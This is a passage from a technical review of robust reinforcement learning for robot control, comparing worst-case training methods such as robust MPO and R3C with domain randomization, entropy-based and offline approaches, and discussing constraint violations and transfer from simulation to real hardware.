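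In the test with three simulators, the worst-case critic made better use of the three given models on these two tasks. This does not settle whether worst-case training beats domain randomization, which is supposed to benefit from variety. The test with 100 perturbations is fairer, but it covers one task with one varying parameter. More perturbations also do not always make domain randomization a stronger competitor. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports that randomizing over a narrow range often improved transfer to shifted dynamics, while widening the range could reduce the gain.

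Five repeats are also few for this comparison. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* found that the worst-case scores of domain randomization varied enormously between random seeds. *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, also notes that high variance makes definitive comparisons difficult. In all but three of its test environments, domain randomization had better worst-case scores than RARL, a method that trains an opponent to disturb the agent.

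Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues tested domain randomization more broadly in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (2022). They sampled parameters from continuous ranges in 19 MuJoCo tasks and trained each agent ten times. Domain randomization had the highest average score on 12 tasks but the highest worst-case score on only three. On one pendulum task, its average score was close to that of their own worst-case method, M2TD3 (932 against 966), but its worst-case score was much lower (318 against 822). These results support worst-case training when worst-case performance matters, but they are not evidence for RE-MPO in particular, which they did not test. Tanabe and colleagues point out that R-MPO needs a finite list of training scenarios and that the choice of scenarios affects its worst-case performance.

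For the simpler problem of controlling linear systems with quadratic costs, however, theory favors domain randomization. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that domain randomization with a well-chosen distribution improves at the best possible rate as data accumulate. The paper's bound for robust control is looser, and it conjectures that this gap reflects a real difference in performance caused by robust control's conservatism.

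### Is the soft-robust agent adversarial?

In the June 2019 draft of the paper, Mankowitz and colleagues call the soft-robust agent "also adversarial, albeit less conservative" and credit this for its advantage over domain randomization. "Adversarial" fits RE-MPO, whose critic uses the most damaging model at every step, but not the soft-robust agent, which averages over the models with the same weights whatever the policy does. The published version no longer applies the word directly to the soft-robust agent.

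The published version instead attributes the difference between domain randomization and the soft-robust agent to the order of operations. Domain randomization averages the TD errors from different simulators, while the soft-robust agent averages the targets and then computes one TD error. But for a given state and action, both produce the same update. In the running example, the three models give targets of 10.0, 8.2 and 2.8. If the current estimate is 9, the TD errors are +1.0, −0.8 and −6.2, which average −2.0. The average target is 7.0, which also gives a TD error of −2.0. The squared losses differ only by the variance of the targets, which doesn't depend on the current estimate and so doesn't affect the gradient.

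The two agents do differ in their experience. The randomized agent trains on whole episodes in each perturbed simulator, while the soft-robust agent stays in the nominal one and uses the others only to look one step ahead. The draft reports that the soft-robust agent did significantly better on both tasks, so the cause is probably this difference or some detail of the training. The result is surprising, because training on whole episodes with a long pole should prepare an agent well for a long pole. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues for that kind of experience on the grounds that it teaches the agent about dangerous trajectories that the nominal model never produces.

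### How much depends on the chosen models

The researchers chose both the training and test values, so they also varied the uncertainty set. In Pendulum, they replaced the third training value with 1.2, 1.3 or 2.0 and tested at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. Performance rose as the third value approached the test values. In Cartpole balance, they tested poles of 2.0 to 2.3 meters and tried third values of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The robust agents were near optimal when the third value was close to the test lengths and got worse at 3.5, though they still beat the baseline.

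The quality of the uncertainty set therefore matters a great deal, and a designer needs a fair idea of the conditions the agent will face. The main Pendulum result benefits from knowing those conditions. Mankowitz and colleagues used training masses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 kilograms in the draft. In the published version, they kept the same test masses but raised the last training mass to 1.4 kilograms, which is closer to them.

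The choice of nominal model matters too. In Cartpole balance, the ordinary agent trained with a half-meter pole and then faced poles at least four times as long. When the researchers used the middle or largest training value as the nominal one, all three agents performed about equally well, so changing the nominal model closed the gap without robust training. In Pendulum, the middle value was still far from the test masses, and the robust agent kept a significant lead. The robust agent did no worse than the ordinary agent in any of these variations.

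The benefit extends beyond MPO. The researchers put the same critic into Stochastic Value Gradients (SVG), an algorithm that improves its policy by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action. On Cartpole and Pendulum, the worst-case and soft-robust versions both did significantly better than ordinary SVG.

### Learning the models from recorded data

All these experiments assume that someone can build the perturbed simulators. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that a factory could instead learn the models from data recorded from its robots, which differ slightly because of wear and manufacturing. To imitate this, they generated a dataset for each of three pole lengths in Cartpole swingup and each of three masses in Pendulum swingup. They trained a transition model on each dataset, used each task's three models as the uncertainty set, and ran R-MPO in the nominal simulator as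 before.

With 100 data points per setting, the agent did poorly because the models were too inaccurate. As the datasets grew, the agent began to outperform R-MPO using the true simulators, especially under large perturbations. With still more data, up to a million points, the two performed alike.

The researchers hypothesize that slightly wrong models scatter their predictions around the true next state, which gives the worst-case critic more bad outcomes to account for. If so, some of the robustness comes from small prediction errors rather than from knowledge of how a longer pole behaves. Adding random noise to the true simulators' next states would test this, but the paper does not report such an experiment. The data also came from simulators with one known change each. Records from working robots would mix several differences and mostly cover the situations that their existing controllers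 produce.

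## What the work offers for moving from simulation to reality

A policy transfers safely from a simulator to a physical machine if it still does its task acceptably and stays within the machine's limits, such as a maximum joint speed or contact force. No simulator reproduces the machine's dynamics exactly, so the policy has to tolerate the difference. The robust methods described so far protect only the return. A walking robot could earn a high return under every model in its uncertainty set while swinging its legs fast enough to damage its joints.

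Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, list changing dynamics and safety limits as separate obstacles to practical use. The other seven are learning from fixed logs, learning from few samples on the real system, many sensors and motors, unclear rewards, decisions that operators cannot interpret, real-time control, and delays. Model misspecification falls under partly observed and changing systems. For example, an agent usually cannot observe the wear on its motors, so the same command may move two robots differently.

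Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also note that real systems rarely come with a good simulator, and that some, such as data center cooling plants, are too complex to model properly. Worst-case training depends on simulators or learned models, so it suits a robot arm with well-understood mechanics much better than a cooling plant.

### Adding limits to the robust objective

In a constrained MDP, each action brings a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost must not exceed a set limit. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020), Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues trained a non-robust agent to respect such limits in ten simulated tasks and then altered the physics. As the changes grew, the agent's return fell and it exceeded its limits by more.

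A robust return does not prevent this, because the model that gives the lowest return need not be the one that gives the highest cost. The paper's R3C objective ("robust return, robust constraint") therefore covers both:

maximize over π: [ min over p ∈ 𝒫 of E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π, p ) ]

subject to: [ max over p′ ∈ 𝒫 of E( c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … | π, p′ ) ] ≤ β

Here c is the cost at each step. A second objective, RC, keeps the worst-case constraint but maximizes the return under the nominal model. It is meant for tasks where changes in the dynamics affect whether the constraint is met much more than they affect the return.

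The algorithm turns the constraint into a penalty by scoring a policy as its worst-case return minus λ times its worst-case cost, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. After each round of learning, it adjusts λ in proportion to the worst-case cost minus the limit β, so the penalty weight keeps rising while that cost exceeds the limit.

Suppose a walker has two gaits and a cost threshold of 2. The fast gait returns 10 under every model, but costs 1 under the nominal model and 5 under the worst one. The slow gait always returns 7 and costs 1.5. A non-robust agent starting at λ = 0 uses the fast gait's nominal cost of 1, which is below the threshold, so λ stays at 0 and the agent keeps the fast gait. The robust agent uses the worst-case cost of 5, which is 3 above the threshold. With a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.3 per update and reaches 0.9 after three. The fast gait then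 scores 10 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the slow one 7 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 5.65, so the agent switches to the slow gait.

The slow gait's cost is below the threshold, so λ then falls to 0.85 and the fast gait scores slightly higher again. An agent with only these two options would keep alternating. Its cost would average 2 during training, but any policy taken from that run might exceed the threshold. A policy that can slow down gradually may settle instead, but a designer would still need to check the final policy. Even a policy that satisfies the constraint can exceed the threshold in individual episodes, because the constraint applies to the expected cost.

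### Two different worst cases

R3C finds the worst model for return and the worst model for cost separately. Suppose a policy has a return of 4 and a cost of 1 when the walker has short legs, and a return of 10 and a cost of 3 when it has long legs. Subtracting cost from return, with λ = 1, gives 3 for the short-legged walker and 7 for the long-legged one. R3C instead combines the short-legged walker's return with the long-legged walker's cost and scores the policy 4 − 3 = 1, although no walker would produce both.

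This separation is correct for enforcing a limit, because the limit has to hold under whichever model is true, regardless of that model's effect on the return. But when the agent trades return against cost, it may reject a policy because of a combination of the two that cannot occur. This adds to the conservatism that rectangularity already causes.

Training works as in robust MPO, but with two critics. One learns the return from the lowest next-state value, and the other learns the cost from the highest. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that both estimates converge for a fixed policy, using the same contraction argument as before. They do not prove that alternately updating the policy and the multiplier leads to a policy that keeps the cost within the limit.

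### Six constrained tasks

The main experiments use the realworldrl-suite, a set of simulated control tasks from *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020). The tasks are built around the obstacles on the 2019 list. Each task has a limit, a threshold for the average cost per step, and one physical parameter that varies. The parameter's nominal value comes first in each training set.

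| Task | Limit | Threshold | Parameter | Training values | Held-out values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swingup | Pole speed near upright | 0.115 | Slider damping | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 9, from 1.0 to 2.6 |
| Cartpole swingup | Pole speed near upright | 0.115 | Joint damping | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 9, from 0.0025 to 0.035 |
| Cartpole swingup | Pole speed near upright | 0.115 | Pole mass | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 9, from 0.05 to 0.8 |
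| Quadruped walk | Joint angles | 0.7 | Shin length | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 10, from 0.85 to 1.2 |
| Walker walk | Joint speed | 0.1 | Thigh length | 0.225, 0.20, 0.17 | 9, from 0.148 to 0.21 |
| Walker walk | Joint speed | 0.1 | Torso length | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | 9, from 0.42 to 0.57 |

Of the 55 held-out settings, 39 lie outside the training range, including every test shin and torso length. The longest test torso exceeds the longest training torso by nearly six times the width of the training range. The worst-case guarantee does not cover these settings, as with the walkers in the ICLR paper.

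The researchers added the objectives to two algorithms: D4PG, a successor of DDPG whose critic predicts a distribution of returns, and DMPO, a version of MPO with the same kind of critic. The baselines were an agent trained to respect the limit but not to be robust (C) and one that is robust only in its return (R). Another variant, SR3C, averages the return over the models but keeps the worst-case cost.

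Returns can reach 1,000 per episode. Overshoot is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not. The penalized return is the return minus 1,000 times the overshoot. The figures are averages over all held-out settings and tasks, with five runs of each agent.

| Agent | D4PG return | D4PG overshoot | D4PG penalized return | DMPO return | DMPO overshoot | DMPO penalized return |
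|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 673 | 0.18 | 491 | 599 | 0.19 | 411 |
| R | 708 | 0.17 | 542 | 686 | 0.19 | 500 |
| RC | 684 | 0.11 | 579 | 674 | 0.12 | 556 |
| R3C | 734 | 0.10 | 635 | 752 | 0.10 | 653 |
| SR3C | 723 | 0.12 | 601 | – | – | – |

Making only the return robust raised it by 87 points with DMPO but left the overshoot at 0.19. This is the paper's clearest evidence that making the return robust and keeping the agent within its limits are separate problems. R3C, which adds the worst-case constraint, cut the overshoot by nearly half. It also had the highest return with both algorithms, but the returns vary a good deal (734 ± 78 for R3C with D4PG, against 673 ± 93 for C), so the reduction in overshoot is more convincing than the gain in return.

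An overshoot of 0.10 is still large, because the threshold is only 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks. If each step that breaks a limit counts as 1, as the yes-or-no form of the limits suggests, a threshold of 0.1 permits 100 violations in a 1,000-step episode, and R3C averaged about 100 more than the thresholds allowed. That may be tolerable for a limit meant to reduce wear, but it would not be for one that keeps a robot from hitting people.

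The averages also hide differences between tasks. In the task that varied the Walker's thigh length, R3C and RC satisfied the limit in the nominal simulator and in the held-out test. Their costs were so far below the threshold that Mankowitz and colleagues describe the solution as possibly too conservative. The C and R agents learned to satisfy the limit in the nominal simulator, so their multipliers quickly fell to zero, and they did badly on the changed body. SR3C was competitive overall but tended to do worse when the perturbations became large.

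### From a changed simulator to a real machine

The paper's abstract emphasizes that the tasks are simulated. The training and test environments share the same physics engine and differ in one parameter, which the researchers chose along with its values. A physical robot may differ from its simulator in many ways at once, and some of those differences may not correspond to any value of the chosen parameter. For example, a set of models with different leg lengths, however wide the range, does not include a delay in the motors.

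Mankowitz and colleagues reply that choosing the uncertainty set by hand is common practice, and that practitioners often have considerable domain knowledge. This is a reasonable answer for masses and lengths, which an engineer can measure or look up. It is weaker for wear, friction and other effects that nobody observes directly, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues include among their reasons for wanting robust policies. The learned models in the ICLR paper help, but only with differences that appear in the recorded data.

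Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that an algorithm for a factory must work on every robot, not just on average, and they recommend counting the violations of each constraint separately. An average over 55 settings cannot show whether a few would have wrecked the machine. The R3C paper does plot individual settings for each task. Encouragingly, R3C's advantage with D4PG on two Cartpole tasks grows as the changes get larger.

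### Searching a range instead of a list

A later method by Tanabe and colleagues replaces the short list of models with a continuous range. Its critic takes the uncertain parameter, such as a mass, as an extra input, so it can estimate the value of an action for any mass in the range. The algorithm keeps several candidates for the worst mass. It repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise the predicted value under the worst candidate, and adjusts that candidate to lower that value. It replaces candidates that drift too close together, or that are rarely the worst, with new random ones.

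Unlike robust MPO and R3C, the method keeps each sampled mass fixed for whole episodes. Tanabe and colleagues compared a DDPG-based version of it with M3DDPG, which also builds on DDPG but picks the worst parameter at every step. The fixed-parameter version had the better worst-case score on 17 of 19 tasks, and on one HalfCheetah task it scored 2,240 to M3DDPG's −130. The researchers attribute the difference to M3DDPG learning overly conservative policies.

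On two tasks with deliberately narrow parameter ranges, domain randomization had the better worst-case score, by 6,760 to 5,270 on HalfCheetah and 3,420 to 2,880 on Hopper. A perfect worst-case optimizer would have scored at least as well. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that the search for a policy and its worst parameter settled on a suboptimal answer, while averaging was easier and almost as cautious over so small a range. This complicates the appeal to domain knowledge, because an engineer who knows the machine well enough to specify a narrow range may be better off with domain randomization.

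### Robustness from randomness

Another approach, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, needs no explicit uncertainty set. It adds a bonus for randomness (entropy) in the policy's actions, which many standard algorithms already include. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove that training with this bonus maximizes a lower bound on a worst-case return. The agent needs only the nominal environment because it learns several ways to do the task, some of which may still work after the environment changes.

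The guarantee requires a different reward from the one the designer cares about. For a positive reward r and episodes of T steps, the agent must train on

r̄ = (1/T) · log r + H(s′ | s, a)

where H is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes low rewards count more heavily. The entropy term is hard to compute without a good model of the dynamics, though it drops out if every state is equally noisy. The set of covered models grows with the policy's entropy, so the designer controls its size through the weight on the bonus but does not choose which models are in it. R3C at least allows an engineer to ask for protection against a particular range of leg lengths.

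Eysenbach and Levine tested agents on a simulated peg-insertion task by searching for the most damaging shift of the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy agents both succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 or 2 centimeters, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and with larger shifts neither did. In other tests, the benefit depended on giving the entropy bonus a large weight.

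In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, including Esther Derman, prove a limit of this approach by showing that no entropy bonus can exactly reproduce the worst-case return over a set of transition models. If the reward is the same everywhere, changing the transitions cannot change the return, so the worst-case correction must be zero. But an entropy bonus does not depend on the reward, so it cannot be zero in this case and correct in others. The result is compatible with Eysenbach and Levine's theorem, which gives only a lower bound.

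Ashlag and colleagues also study a bonus for visiting a wide variety of states. Random actions tend to scatter the agent around a single route, which is little help if an obstacle blocks that route. The bonus encourages the agent to learn several routes. In their experiments, it helped when they added obstacles and did no harm under smaller, more uniform changes. The advantage shrank when the agent had few trial runs to estimate its visits from.

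### Learning from recorded data

Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset, which avoids both the perturbed simulators and risky exploration on the machine. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DR-SAC*, first fit a nominal model to the data. Their uncertainty set contains every model within a KL divergence δ of it, and they find the worst case by adjusting a single number κ:

min over p of E_p[V(s′)] = max over κ ≥ 0 of [ −κ · log E_p₀[exp(−V(s′)/κ)] − κδ ]

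Here p₀ is the nominal model. The designer now chooses a radius instead of a list of pole lengths, but a radius is harder to relate to a physical change. A KL set can also only reweight next states that have nonzero probability under the nominal model. If that model predicts one next state with certainty, the set contains only that prediction and the agent gains no robustness. The method's robustness to a longer pole must therefore depend on how widely the learned model spreads its predictions.

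In simulation, DR-SAC earned 9.8 times the reward of its non-robust counterpart, SAC, when Cui and colleagues cut the engine power of a lunar lander by 30%. The gain was much smaller on HalfCheetah, where DR-SAC's reward stayed above 6,300 as the damping changed by up to 50%, while SAC's fell below 5,950.

*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to robust MPO. The method trains several models on the same dataset and, for each state and action, uses whichever gives the lowest target. Where data are plentiful, the models make similar predictions, so the worst case is close to the ordinary one. Their predictions differ more where data are scarce, which makes the agent cautious. The method did well on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, but those scores mainly measure how a policy copes with limited data rather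 than with a changed body.

Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, address a setting much like transfer from simulation to reality, with plenty of data from an imperfect simulator and a little from the real target robot. In their experiments, the target robot was also simulated. They first showed that an existing method was fragile on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The policy lost 18%, 41% and 72% of its score under easy, medium and hard changes to the robot's joints. With only a tenth of the target robot's data, it lost 56%, 77% and 87%.

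Their own method, DROCO, uses ordinary targets for data from the target robot and worst-case targets only for data from the simulator. It takes the worst case from a group of models trained on the target robot's data. This limits the caution to the less trustworthy data, whereas R3C applies it to every transition. The designer can strengthen or weaken this caution by adjusting a penalty.

### Evidence from physical robots

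Domain randomization has a much longer record on real hardware. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) credits it with much of the transfer from simulation to reality in both perception and control. Another survey, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), lists adversarial training as a way to reduce mismatches in motors, sensors and dynamics, but lists domain randomization as a way to reduce every kind of gap the survey considers.

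Mankowitz, Tanabe and their colleagues compared worst-case training with domain randomization only in simulation, so their results cannot settle which works better on a real robot. A fair trial would give both methods the same simulator and parameter ranges, run the policies on the same robots, and measure constraint violations as well as return. It would also need several robots, or one robot in several conditions, because testing one robot in one condition would reveal little about worst-case performance.

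Domain randomization can also make policies too conservative. *PIN-WM* (2025), which concerns robots that push objects without grasping them, argues that sampling parameters uniformly covers far more variation than the real world contains and often produces conservative policies that perform worse. It instead learns a physics-based model of the objects and randomizes around that. Mixing in real data is another option. *Physical AI* describes a 2025 study of a robot arm and a humanoid in which adding simulated data to real demonstrations improved real-world performance by an average of 38%.

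*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) lets a policy trained with domain randomization keep learning on the real robot, rather than staying fixed once it leaves the simulator. Safety constraints limit the risk of this further training. The policy can then adapt to the robot's actual dynamics and act somewhat less cautiously than it had to when those dynamics were unknown.
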